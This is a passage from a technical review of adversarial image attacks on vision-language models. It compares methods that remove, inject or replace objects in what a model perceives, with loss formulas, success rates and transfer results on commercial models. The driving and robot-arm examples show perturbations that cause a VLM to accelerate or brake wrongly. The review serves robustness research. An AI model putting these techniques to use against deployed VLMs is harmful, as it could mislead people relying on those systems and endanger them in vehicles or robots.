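Value features skip only the last round of mixing, so whatever they contain about the dog is already in the last layer's input. The matrix that computes them can suppress some channels, but it can't add local information.

This suggests a simpler explanation for V-Attack's advantage, which is that patch features may be a poor target mainly because the attack scores them by cosine similarity. The last layer's input contains the dog's information at or near the dog's patches, along with strong channels that nearly all patches share. LLaVA-1.5's connector is a trained two-layer network and can learn to ignore those channels. Cosine similarity still counts them, so an attack that optimizes it on patch features gets a weak signal. The value matrix reduces the shared channels, so cosine similarity better reflects the dog's information.

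An easy way to test the two explanations is to subtract the average patch feature from every patch, or drop the few strongest channels, and then repeat X-Attack. If X-Attack then matched V-Attack, the strong channels would explain the original gap. If it still did worse, mixing or CLIP's lack of training on the final patch features would be a more plausible explanation.

It is also uncertain how far the diagnosis generalises. Nie and colleagues analysed only CLIP-L/14, which isn't among the three surrogates in their main attack. Lan and colleagues' measurements cover one of those surrogates, CLIP-B/16. DINO doesn't have the same strong channels, so value features may have a smaller advantage in similar encoders.

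V-Attack's scores also don't show that its changes are more local than those of other attacks, because they don't cover the rest of the scene. If the selection spread from the dog to the woman and the sofa, the score could rise. The experiments change one concept per image, although Nie and colleagues introduce the problem by describing how hard it is to change three. With a second pair of words, such as "sofa" and "bench", both losses would share one pixel budget, and any patch showing the edge of the dog against the sofa could be in both selections.

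### Rivals and follow-up work in 2026

Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, attack patch vectors directly and still keep much of the scene. Their goal is only to hide an object. The attacker supplies its bounding box, and the loss makes the vectors inside resemble those of the background in several late layers. It also has the term that V-Attack lacks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B}\lVert z_j(x+\delta) - z_j(x)\rVert^2$$

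Here B is the set of background patches and z_j is the vector at patch j, so the term penalizes any change outside the box. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack removed the object from 98% of captions for ImageNet photographs and 95% for COCO. The captions kept 86% and 82%, respectively, of the objects that the model had named before the attack. Removing the term lowered the share of objects kept.

The attack has large advantages in this experiment, with full access to the model and a budget of 0.2 (51/255), more than three times V-Attack's. The separately reported rate of invented objects should not count as independent evidence, because in nearly every row it is exactly one minus the preservation score, although the definitions of the two measures don't imply this. Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that patch vectors are too entangled for local changes.

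Zhang and colleagues also use patch-level vectors, and match each visual token with the token at the same position in the target image. Each patch therefore has its own target, but the targets come from a whole new scene. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) presents attacks that change one object into another, and shows examples in which the new object appears consistently in captions, localisation, region labels and detection. Agreement across tasks is a good sign that the model's representation of the object has changed, rather than just one answer about it.

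Later work has begun to cite V-Attack's explanation as an established result. *GeoThreat* (2026), which attacks VLMs that interpret satellite and aerial images, credits V-Attack with better control through "disentangled value features" in its review of earlier work. This citation doesn't replicate the finding. A useful replication would rerun V-Attack and X-Attack with the same selected patches on several encoders, and would include questions about the sofa and the woman as well as the dog.

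## Removing the old concept, adding the new one and leaving the rest alone

To turn the dog on the sofa into a cat, an attack has to remove the dog, add the cat and leave the sofa and the woman as they are. Attacks often achieve one of these without the others. Removal is the easiest, because an attacker can achieve it by disrupting the model's recognition of the whole image. Adding a chosen target is harder, and only a few studies measure whether the model still recognizes the rest of the scene correctly.

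### Damage without a target

*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents VT-Attack, an untargeted attack on the image encoder that raises the sum of three losses. The first moves each patch feature away from its value in the clean image. The second groups the patch features into clusters, which tend to follow objects and regions, and moves each feature away from the centre of its cluster. The third moves the summary vector away from a caption of the image.

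Under an attack with a budget of 8/255, LLaVA described a dog lying on the ground as "a person holding a cellphone" and a dessert as "two people are standing together". Both descriptions are fluent, but the attacker chose neither. When several models received the same attacked image, they gave unrelated answers. The attack also raised perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to its own text. It rose from 1.7 to 4.5 for LLaVA, but only from 2.4 to 3.0 for BLIP-2.

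*PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the features of 3,000 photographs into 20 clusters, averages each cluster into a prototype, and pushes the image towards the prototype least similar to it. The prototype mainly gives the attack a steady direction away from the original image and is not itself a concept. Using a plain average instead worked almost as well. At a budget of 2/255, PA-Attack lowered LLaVA-1.5's captioning score from 115.5 to 6.1, while VT-Attack lowered it only to 66.8.

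PA-Attack's effect on yes/no questions shows how thoroughly it removes things. One of its tests asks whether particular objects are in the picture and reports an F1 score. Let r be the share of present objects that the model confirms, and f the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms. If half the questions concern present objects, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

The score fell from 84.5% to 29.6%. Since f lies between 0 and 1, r must lie between 17% and 35%, so the model failed to confirm at least 65% of the objects that were present. An attacker who doesn't care what else disappears therefore needs very little budget to remove the source concept.

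Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, pursued both goals on the same image encoders. Each attack ran for 50 steps with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, and a judge compared one-sentence descriptions:

| Goal | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Granite-Vision | FastVLM | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any different description | 94% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
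| A description of the target image | 9% | 41% | 26% | 2% |

Larger budgets never raised a targeted success rate above 47%. Zini and colleagues conclude that disrupting a description is fundamentally easier than steering it. Their evidence for this is convincing, but the size of the gap depends on the attack. They used fifty steps, which is few for a targeted attack. Under a stricter test, another method completely replaced the source in 66% of images on a larger Qwen2.5-VL, at only 8/255.

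### Matching every visual token to a target

That method is TokRA, short for token-level representation alignment, by Zhang and colleagues. It requires full access to the model. Qwen3-VL, their main test model, gives its language model four sets of visual tokens for each image, one at the input and three through DeepStack. Every token corresponds to a fixed block of 32 × 32 pixels, whatever the picture shows. The attacker can therefore resize a target photograph to match the source and pair the tokens by position:

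$$L = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_s^{(i)}(x+\delta),\; f_s^{(i)}(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

Here f_s^(i) is token i in set s, and N is the number of tokens per set. One loss covers both injection and removal, because a token that shows the dog's head moves away from the dog when it moves towards a token that shows a cat's ear.

The test used 469 pairs of photographs from 102 categories. Complete replacement means that the model names the target, confirms it and denies the source:

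| Model and result | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, target confirmed | 35.0% | 80.6% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, complete replacement | 8.7% | 38.2% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, target confirmed | 38.8% | 79.5% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, complete replacement | 6.8% | 33.0% | 66.1% |

At a perturbation size of 16/255, complete replacement on Qwen3-VL reached 72%. The target appears well before the replacement is complete. Even at 8/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the target but failed another part of the test in about a third of images.

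The attack that forces an output text levelled off near 24% from a budget of 4/255 onwards. At 4/255, it left 44.3% of images in partial replacement, close to TokRA's 42.4%. With more budget, TokRA achieved complete replacement in many of these images, while the output-text attack mostly didn't. The output-text attack's loss rewards the target word but has no term for the source.

### Why the adapted PA-Attack failed

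When Zhang and colleagues gave PA-Attack a target image, it often removed the source but almost never added the target. The gap was even wider on video, where 74% of answers at 16/255 denied the source and 4% named the target.

The explanation in the paper's main text is that PA-Attack has a global objective, whereas TokRA matches tokens by position. But according to the appendix, the adapted PA-Attack also matches each patch with the patch at the same position in the target. Other differences are more likely to matter. PA-Attack's loss covers only the encoder's final output, so it doesn't constrain the DeepStack tokens. Its step size is 4/255, so at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 every step moves each pixel value to one of its limits.

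A further experiment with TokRA at 4/255 supports the first of these reasons:

| What the attack matches | Complete replacement |
|---|---|
| Main set of tokens only | 12.6% |
| Three DeepStack sets only | 50.1% |
| All four sets (TokRA) | 38.2% |
| All four sets, just before the connector's final layers | 47.1% |

The DeepStack tokens contribute most, and matching them alone works better than the full method. With 469 pairs, a gap of 12 points is unlikely to be due to chance. This is evidence against the idea that an attack must constrain every visual token, and it suggests that weighting the four sets equally is a poor choice.

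### Results on video

For video, Zhang and colleagues used 128 pairs of five-second clips. At a budget of 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most one level, TokRA completely replaced the source in 35.9% of videos, and the model confirmed the target in 70.3%. The same budget achieved almost no complete replacements on images. At 2/255, the video figures rose to 63.3% and 90.6%. Even at larger budgets, replacement was still only partial in about a quarter of the videos.

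It is unclear why video is easier. The clips come from a different dataset, and some of the confirmations aren't due to the attack, since the model confirmed the target in 16% of videos even when PA-Attack barely affected it. The number of tokens doesn't explain the difference, because the rate of complete replacement varied by less than 8 points across sampling rates from 0.5 to 4 frames per second. Part of the reason may be that each video token covers two frames, which the attacker can change separately, whereas an image enters the encoder as the same picture twice.

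The attack alters only the frames that the model samples. If the model samples at another rate, it may receive unaltered frames instead.

### What TokRA leaves open

TokRA's target is a whole photograph, so its loss pushes the sofa and the woman towards the new scene as strongly as it pushes the dog. Both test models belong to the Qwen family. The attack didn't converge within 500 steps on LLaVA-1.5, and Zhang and colleagues report no results for that model. The rates depend on a single unvalidated judge.

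A local version would be easy to define. Tokens outside the dog's blocks could have their own clean-image values as targets, and tokens inside could have targets from a picture of a cat. The loss would then cover preservation of the background, but the attacker would have to weight the two parts. If the dog covers 8% of the tokens and their initial cosine with the cat tokens is 0.3, the unaltered photograph already has a mean cosine of 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.944 with the targets. Without weighting, the background would dominate the loss, as it did in the attack that hid pedestrians from a segmentation network.

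### Semantic fusion

In many of TokRA's results, the model merges source and target content into one coherent but false description, which Zhang and colleagues call semantic fusion. In their image example, an attack at 4/255 is meant to turn a dog into a cat, and the model describes the target's tabby cat lying on the source's sunlit stone steps. The attack counts as a complete replacement because the strict test does not check the steps.

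In both video examples, at 1/255, the model combines the target's action with details from the source. In one, the source is a film scene and the target shows someone peeling potatoes. The model describes a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but the woman, the outdoor setting and the "SHALIMAR" watermark in its description all come from the film. When asked for the main object or activity, it answers "banana", which is in neither video. In the other example, the source shows a cat in a kitchen. The model describes a cooking scene in which someone pours sauce, but includes a red-capped bottle and patterned tiles from the cat's kitchen.

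The stone steps survived alongside the cat because the attack fell short of its goal. A perfect match would have replaced them with the target's background. The outcome looks like the ideal result for someone who wants to change only the animal, but the attacker didn't choose what would survive. In the film example, the setting and a person survived. Zhang and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions only in their examples, so how often fusion occurs is unknown.

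### Removing or adding one object for a robot

An attacker has a practical reason to preserve the rest of the scene when a VLM guides a robot or a vehicle. Such a system reasons from a camera image and fixed instructions. If an attack turns a road into a plate of fruit, the VLM can't relate the image to driving and makes no decision. To cause a wrong decision that the system will carry out, the attacker has to change one object and leave the lanes and the traffic light unchanged.

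*AdvEDM* (2025) presents one attack that removes an object and another that adds one. Both need the VLM's image encoder and its matching text encoder, but not its language model. The removal attack, AdvEDM-R, selects the 20% of patches whose features are most similar to the object's name. It then lowers

$$L = w_1\cos(c', t)\; -\; w_2\sum_{i \in O}\cos(z'_i, m_i)\; -\; w_3\sum_{i \notin O}\cos(a'_i z'_i,\; a_i z_i)$$

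The set O contains the selected patches. The first term moves the summary vector c′ of the attacked image away from the name t. In the second, the features z′ of the selected patches move towards m, the features they would have if their pixels were blank. The third keeps the other patches close to their clean features z, with a and a′ as attention weights. (If the attack compares patches one at a time and each weight is a single number, the weights cancel out, because cosine similarity ignores length.)

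To add an object, AdvEDM-A uses a 100 × 100 pixel background region and a generated picture of the object alone. It matches the region's features to those of the picture and moves the summary vector towards an equal mix of the original photograph and the generated picture. A preservation term again applies to the remaining patches.

The study measures preservation by having a language model list the objects in two descriptions, D for the clean image and D′ for the attacked one:

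$$\text{preservation} = \frac{|D \cap D'|}{|D|}$$

If the clean description names a dog, a sofa, a woman, a lamp and a cushion, and the description after the attack keeps only the sofa, the woman and the lamp, the rate is 60%. Applied literally, this formula gives only 80% to an attack that removes the dog and keeps everything else, because the dog belongs to D. Invented objects don't lower the rate, so a description that keeps all five objects and adds a giraffe still scores 100%.

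On 1,000 photographs with a budget of 8/255, the averages over five open VLMs were:

| Attack | Object removed or added | Objects preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack on CLIP | 73.9% | 19.2% |
| AttackVLM, text matching | 83.1% | 14.8% |
| AttackVLM, image matching | 85.2% | 11.3% |
| AdvEDM-R | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| AdvEDM-A | 70.2% | 71.6% |

The attack with the highest success rate has the lowest preservation rate. When the researchers removed the preservation term, preservation fell to about 35% for AdvEDM-R and 40% for AdvEDM-A, on a smaller set of 100 images. This is good evidence that an attacker has to optimize for preservation explicitly.

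Preservation also fell sharply at budgets of 12/255 and above. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best achievable result can't get worse. The fall more likely comes from the weights in the loss, where w₂ is ten times w₃, so the attack uses the extra budget to change the object even when this makes preservation worse.

The two averages don't show how often an attack both removes the object and preserves the scene. A failed attack may leave the description intact and so raise the average preservation score. If the 23.2% of AdvEDM-R attacks that failed all scored 100% for preservation, the successful ones would average only (66.7 − 23.2)/76.8, or 57%. Reporting preservation for successful attacks alone would avoid this problem.

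In the driving tests, an attack succeeded if the VLM made the decision that fit the altered scene. On two sets of 100 road images, AdvEDM-R succeeded 74.5% and 80.8% of the time, and AdvEDM-A 71.5% and 76.3%. The older attacks succeeded 14% to 20% of the time. In one example, removing the truck ahead led the VLM to accelerate, and it still recognised the green light correctly. Adding a pedestrian led it to brake. With a robot arm and 100 photographs of objects on a desk, the success rates were 68.8% for removal and 64.5% for addition. These tests don't count the preserved objects, but a valid decision requires the model to still recognise the situation.

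The researchers then attacked commercial models, using four surrogates and a budget of 16/255. AdvEDM-R's success rate fell to 58% on GPT-4o, 55% on Gemini 2.0 and 60% on Claude 3.5, and AdvEDM-A's fell by about 30 points. AdvEDM-R's preservation rate rose slightly, to 70.0%, probably because more of the attacks failed. By the same calculation as before, the preservation rate among its successful attacks might average only 48%.

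AdvEDM comes close to a local semantic attack, but its experiments don't include replacing one object with another. AdvEDM-R removes the dog without putting anything in its place, and AdvEDM-A would add a cat somewhere else in the room.

### Testing preservation with a question

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, check the rest of the scene with a second question. Their attack, IPGA-R, pulls the output of a Q-Former towards a target text, and it penalises changes in the 29 of its 32 vectors that are least similar to that text:

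$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \lambda\sum_{i \notin \text{top 3}} \lVert q'_i - q_i\rVert^2$$

where q and q′ are a vector's values for the clean and the attacked image. Each of 1,065 test cases had a target question with a false answer, such as a wrong colour for a coat, and an unrelated question about another part of the picture. All the models had answered both correctly before the attack. With a budget of 8/255 and a surrogate that shares each model's image encoder, the results were:

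| | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the false answer | 83% | 86% | 67% | 65% | 52% |
| Still answers the unrelated question correctly | 85% | 86% | 74% | 77% | 83% |
| Both, at least | 68% | 72% | 41% | 42% | 36% |

The last row follows from the other two. If 83% of images pass one test and 85% pass the other, at least 68% must pass both. This is stronger evidence that injection and preservation succeed together than two separate averages over descriptions would be.

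Asking one unrelated question is a lenient test, and some of these questions need only a yes or no. An older attack with no preservation term still left 61% of the unrelated answers correct on BLIP-2. The fairest way to measure the term's effect is to compare Cao and colleagues' attack with and without it. On BLIP-2, adding the term raised correct unrelated answers from 80.6% to 85.2% without reducing the attack's success. On GPT-4, 93% of unrelated answers stayed correct, but mostly because the attack had little effect, producing the false answer in only 17% of cases.

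### Which requirements each study tests

| Study | Target injection | Source removal | Preservation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Cao and colleagues; Mei and colleagues | no target | only as general damage | no | several tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | yes | no | three questions |
| V-Attack | yes, but in one score with removal | yes, but in one score with injection | no | average of three questions |
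| *AdvEDM*, removal | no target | yes | objects in a description | no |
| *AdvEDM*, addition | yes | no source | objects in a description | no |
| Guesmi and Shafique | no target | yes | objects in a description | no |
| Cao and colleagues | one false answer | not separately | one unrelated question | no |

None of these studies tests all four requirements. Those that measure preservation remove an object, add one, or change one answer, while those that replace one thing with another don't measure what happens to the rest of the picture.

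### How context restores a removed object

Removal can fail even when the attack has erased the object's visual evidence, because a VLM also has expectations about what belongs in a scene. A simple model of belief shows how. The odds that the model reports an object are its prior odds, given the rest of the scene, times a factor for the visual evidence at the object's place:

$$\text{odds of "yes"} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{evidence factor}$$

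If a desk with a keyboard gives a computer mouse prior odds of 9 to 1, an attack that removes all evidence of the mouse brings the factor to 1, and the model still answers "yes" 90% of the time. To make "no" the likelier answer, the factor has to fall below 1/9, so the patches must provide evidence of an empty desk. For a dog on a sofa, with prior odds of perhaps 1 to 4, removing the evidence is enough. Guesmi and Shafique make the object's patches resemble the background, which fits this account, whereas AdvEDM-R's blank patches leave a gap where the background should be.

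VLMs can report expected objects that are missing from an image even when the image hasn't been attacked. One example in *AutoHallusion* (2024) is a picture of a modern kitchen with the bar stools edited out. LLaVA-1.6 correctly said that there were no bar stools, but when asked another version of the question, it said that there was one.

*ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,595 photographs, each with one of two objects that usually appear together removed. In one, a skateboard has no wheels, and the model is asked what material the wheels are made of. With standard prompts, the Qwen and InternVL models answered between 39% and 65% of questions correctly. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help, and it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy from 55.6% to 47.2%. Many of the questions are deliberately misleading, so plain questions would probably cause fewer errors.

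For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from an object in each of 452 photographs, such as the handlebar of a bicycle, and asked whether the part was visible. Nine VLMs from 2026 correctly answered "not visible" for only 40% to 70% of the edited photographs, although they answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the originals. Human annotators answered correctly for 98% of the edited photographs. These results probably exaggerate the problem for whole objects, because a bicycle implies a handlebar much more strongly than a sofa implies a dog.

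Luo and colleagues also applied a simple linear classifier to the internal vectors of the language model in Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that Zhang and colleagues attacked. The classifier ranked an edited photograph as more likely to be edited than an original in 89% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the layer. The model's immediate answers gave the correct ranking in 82%, and after reasoning the model was right about only 29% of the edited photographs. Its internal vectors may therefore contain evidence that the part is missing, which the model doesn't use when it answers. This isn't proof, because the classifier could also be detecting traces of the editing.

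The language model's expectations can also blend two scenes. The model has to write one description from visual tokens that partly belong to each picture, and each word it writes makes some continuations more likely. In the sauce example, it described the red-capped bottle left over from the cat video as olive oil and used that as a clue to the recipe. The "banana" in the potato video may similarly be a guess at what someone would peel with a knife. Expectations are not needed to explain the tabby on the stone steps, because the tokens for the steps may have kept their original content, which the model then described.

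The edited photograph suggested earlier as the reference for a swap can also help distinguish failures of the attack from failures due to context. The evaluator paints the dog out and asks the unattacked model the same questions. If the model still reports a dog in 20% of the edited photographs, an attack that reaches 80% removal works about as well as a real edit.

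## Carrying the change over to a model the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker who can't inspect a VLM has to compute the perturbation on other networks, called surrogates, and hope that it transfers. The perturbation usually loses some of its effect, as AdvEDM's results on commercial models and V-Attack's results with a single surrogate showed.

### What two image encoders share

Any two encoders trained on captioned photographs must learn to tell a dog from a truck, because captions nearly always mention which one is shown. They are less likely to agree on finer distinctions, such as between a dog and a cat. Suppose one perturbation moves the surrogate's features one unit from "dog" towards "truck", and another moves them one unit from "dog" towards "cat". On the attacked model, the first might produce a shift of 0.8 and the second a shift of 0.3. If that model changes its answer at 0.5,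 the attacker can make it answer "truck" but not "cat".

*On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues) gives an example that fits this account. The source image showed a black bird eating an apple, and the target was a black cat next to a cowboy hat. After the attack, the VLM still described a black bird, but now it was pecking at "a piece of food" instead of an apple, and the description didn't mention a cat.

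Li, Yang and colleagues point to two barriers to transfer. Encoders differ between models in architecture and weights, and so do connectors, because each is trained to fit the encoder and language model it links. Their attack, MABA, trains a stand-in connector on the surrogate. It lowered caption scores by 58% on average and question-answering accuracy by 32%, but it doesn't aim for a particular output, so these figures measure only disruption.

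The patch grid also matters, especially for a local change. CLIP-B/32, a common surrogate, divides a 224-pixel image into 7 × 7 patches, while LLaVA-1.5 uses 24 × 24. A dog that covers 8% of the picture fills about 46 patches in LLaVA-1.5 but only about 4 in CLIP-B/32. Most of those 4 also show some of the sofa, so the surrogate is of little use for separating the two.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (February 2026, revised in October), which introduced M-Attack-V2, measured transfer between ten encoders on 1,000 images. It concludes that transfer is hardest across patch sizes, but its scores support this only in part. Scores can be compared only when the attacked encoder is the same, because the typical similarity between two images differs from encoder to encoder. For each of the two CLIP models with 32-pixel patches, the best surrogate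 was the other one, with scores of 0.49 and 0.58, while encoders with smaller patches scored at most 0.34 and 0.39. For a CLIP model with 16-pixel patches, however, surrogates with 32-pixel patches scored 0.53 and 0.55, almost as high as one with the same patch size (0.57).

Training also made a clear difference. When the attack targeted the base version of DINOv2, which learned without captions, other DINOv2 models scored 0.32 and 0.45 as surrogates, while no CLIP model exceeded 0.24, even with the same patch size.

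The effect of resolution is harder to isolate. *SGHA-Attack* succeeded on 96% of images against LLaVA and 73% against LLaVA-NeXT, which uses a higher-resolution version of the same CLIP encoder. The success rate of image matching fell further, from 61% to 16%. But LLaVA-NeXT's language model is also more than five times as large as LLaVA's, so resolution may not be the only cause.

### Failures that involve no transfer

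A targeted attack can fail even when the attacker has the encoder of the model under attack. Zini and colleagues reached their target photograph on Phi-3.5-Vision only 2% of the time, although they computed each perturbation on that model's own encoder. Transfer between models therefore can't explain the low success rate.

Phi-3.5-Vision doesn't seem to be robust, although Zini and colleagues interpret the result that way. Their untargeted attack nearly always changed the model's description. Quadrupling the budget left the targeted success rate at about 2%, so the limit on pixel changes wasn't the obstacle either. The search is a more likely cause, since it was short and minimised the squared distance between two sets of features.

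An evaluator can separate failures to change the concept from failures to transfer by measuring two rates. Let w be the share of images on which an attack achieves its full goal with access to the encoder, and r the share of those successes that carry over to the model the attacker can't inspect. If we ignore images that succeed only on the second model, the final success rate is w × r. An attack with w = 0.4 and r = 0.25 succeeds on 10% of images, and so does one with w = 0.1 and r = 1. The first attack needs better surrogates, while the second already transfers perfectly and needs a better way to change the concept.

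### Why overlapping crops give unrelated gradients

M-Attack optimises a different random crop at every step. The M-Attack-V2 paper reports that two crops can give very different gradients for the pixels they share, even when they share most of them. With the target held fixed, the cosine between the gradients of two source crops fell below 0.1 once their overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) dropped below 0.8. Between consecutive steps of M-Attack, where the target crop changes too, the cosine was close to zero.

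The fixed patch grid is the main reason a vision transformer's gradients differ between nearly identical crops. If a crop moves 5 pixels sideways and the patches are 14 pixels wide, every patch loses 36% of its content and takes in the same amount from its neighbour, even though the two crops overlap by 98%. The changed patches then change the attention weights throughout the network. The gradient also has large values at only a few pixels, so a small misalignment can ruin the match between two crops' gradients. The gradients of ResNet-50, a convolutional network without such a grid, stayed consistent when crops overlapped heavily.

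Cropping the target causes a different problem because each new crop changes what the image is optimised towards. If the target shows a cat on a car and one crop contains mostly snow, that step optimises the image towards snow. Cropping the source only gives another view of the perturbation.

M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients from K source crops, normally ten, before each update. Let σ² be the variance of a single crop's gradient around the mean over all crops, and ρ the average correlation between the crops' deviations from that mean. The paper gives the bound

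$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

For ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, this is 0.1σ² + 0.9 × 0.1σ² = 0.19σ², so the typical error is √0.19 ≈ 44% of its size with one crop. A hundred crops would lower the bound to 0.109σ², and the typical error to 33%, for ten times the computation. The bound stays above 0.1σ² however many crops are used. The errors are correlated even though the crops are drawn independently, because all the crops are compared with the same view of the target and share any error that comes from that view.

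How much averaging improves the direction of the attack depends on the mean gradient's share of a single crop's squared gradient length. Suppose the mean over all crops accounts for a tenth and the deviation from it for the rest. With the numbers above, averaging ten crops reduces the squared deviation to 0.19 of its original value, so the mean then accounts for 1/(1 + 9 × 0.19), or 37%. In the experiments, the cosine between consecutive steps rose from near zero to about 0.2.

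M-Attack-V2 also keeps the target more stable. It crops away at most 10% of the target image and adds two similar photographs from COCO as secondary targets. It uses momentum to carry gradients over from earlier steps and adds a fourth surrogate for variety. The secondary targets could make the attack lose detail, because two other pictures of cats on cars will share little with the first beyond the subject. The keyword results below show no sign of this.

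### Results on models from 2026

The main test used 100 pairs of unrelated photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. As before, an attack succeeded if the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol in this test, scored the similarity above 0.3. "All keywords" is the full keyword matching rate.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra, success | GPT-6 Astra, all keywords | Claude Sonnet 5.5, success | Claude Sonnet 5.5, all keywords |
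|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (best of three surrogates) | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| SGHA-Attack | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| SSA-CWA | 11% | 2% | 17% | 8% |
| AnyAttack | 28% | 5% | 31% | 8% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 10% | 85% | 30% |
| FOA-Attack | 44% | 12% | 87% | 37% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 20% | 97% | 48% |

On 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-6 Astra 53% of the time and matched all keywords 18% of the time, so the smaller test overstated the attack's performance only slightly.

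The keyword rates suggest that some attacks don't transfer to GPT-6 Astra at all and that the others transfer in less detail. Suppose again that each target has three keywords, which appear independently, now with probability p. With p = 0.78, 99% of descriptions would contain at least one keyword, 88% at least two and 47% all three, close to the actual rates of 99%, 88% and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. No single p fits the rates on GPT-6 Astra, which are 69%, 50% and 20%. A mixture does fit. If no keywords appear for 28% of images and each keyword has a 65% chance of appearing for the rest, the predicted rates are 69%, 52% and 20%. Real targets have roughly one to four keywords, and the fit is partly luck, but this is a reasonable reading of the figures.

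M-Attack-V2 outperforms M-Attack on all the commercial models in the test, so its advantage is well established. How much each of its parts contributes is much less certain. Removing the averaging over crops lowered success on GPT-6 Astra by 11 points. But under what appear to be the same settings, the complete attack scored 60% on that model in one table and 69% in another, and its scores on GPT-6 Luna ranged from 58% to 76%. A ten-point difference between versions of the attack could therefore easily come from rerunning it.

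These results require a large perturbation. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on at most 20% of images against the three GPT-6 models at 4/255, and on 44% to 51% at 8/255. People told to look for perturbations spotted 27% of the attacked images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

### Why SGHA-Attack scored 79% in one paper and 2% in another

*SGHA-Attack* reports reaching the target in 79% of cases on GPT-4o, 67% on Gemini 2.0 and 26% on Claude 3.5, with the same budget and number of steps. In M-Attack-V2's test on six newer commercial models, SGHA-Attack reached the target in between 1% and 4% of cases.

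The newer models don't fully explain this, since M-Attack scored 85% on one of them and 95% on another. The two papers ran different attacks under the same name. For commercial models, the original SGHA-Attack ran inside M-Attack's framework, which uses random crops. The rerun averaged the published objective over three CLIP encoders and, judging by its description, left the crops out. Because the original's five generated pictures of the target aren't public, the rerun also used the target photograph itself.

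The missing crops probably matter most. In SGHA-Attack's experiments on commercial models, image matching without crops never reached the target, even at 16/255, while M-Attack reached it on GPT-4o 47% of the time. So SGHA-Attack's extra terms, which match intermediate layers and several pictures of the target, can add a good deal to an attack that already transfers, but they don't seem to make an attack transfer by themselves.

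An evaluator who had run only the published code would have concluded that all six models resist SGHA-Attack.

### More varied surrogates and more layers

MPCAttack, also from 2026, uses a broader set of surrogates: three CLIP models, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small VLM. In M-Attack-V2's test, MPCAttack succeeded 48% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 98% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and matched all keywords in 8% and 51% of cases. When M-Attack-V2 added DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to its own surrogates, its success rate on GPT-6 Astra rose from 60% to 73%, and the rate at which it matched all keywords rose from 20% to 29%. With the same surrogates as MPCAttack, M-Attack-V2's success rate was 74%. Variety among surrogates helps, but how an attack combines them matters at least as much on GPT-6 Astra.

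Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, come from the group that built V-Attack, but here they aim at whole scenes. Their O-Attack uses only three CLIP models and gets more out of each. They found that a surrogate and an attacked VLM don't always represent images most alike in their final layers, so O-Attack matches the target across a range of late layers. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates at each step (dropout), and it penalises disagreement. If s stands for the alignment scores across surrogates and crops, the attack raises

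$$\operatorname{mean}(s) - \lambda\,\operatorname{variance}(s)$$

once for similarity to the target image, and once for similarity to a caption of the target minus similarity to a caption of the source. With λ = 1, a perturbation that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three surrogates gets 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. One that scores 0.65 on all three gets 0.65 and wins. The penalty favours content that every surrogate recognises, which should make the result more likely to carry over.

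O-Attack was tested on 24 VLMs with 1,000 image pairs at 16/255, and a success required a similarity rating above 0.5, which is stricter than M-Attack-V2's rule:

| | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 47% | 44% | 77% |
| Average of 10 frontier models | 36% | 66% | 65% | 77% |
| Average of 14 other models | 49% | 70% | 72% | 82% |

M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack perform about equally well here, although M-Attack-V2 was well ahead on the GPT-6 models in its own paper. O-Attack has not yet had an independent test like this one. At the strictest similarity thresholds, its success rate approaches zero on many models and its lead over FOA-Attack narrows.

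The example descriptions show that fine detail is often lost in the transfer. In one example, a picture of a toy fire engine was altered to match a target image of geese on water. The descriptions from all nineteen models shown included water birds, but ten identified them as geese and nine as ducks. Many also included a colourful dock or boat beside the birds, presumably a remnant of the fire engine. In another example, a motorboat was meant to become sheep in a field. Nearly all the descriptions included sheep, but many placed them in a truck or trailer, and five still included the brand name Yamaha. Nie and colleagues chose these examples, and some models might also label the geese as ducks in the unaltered target. Even so, the descriptions agreed on the kind of animal but differed on the species, as one would expect if encoders share coarse categories best.

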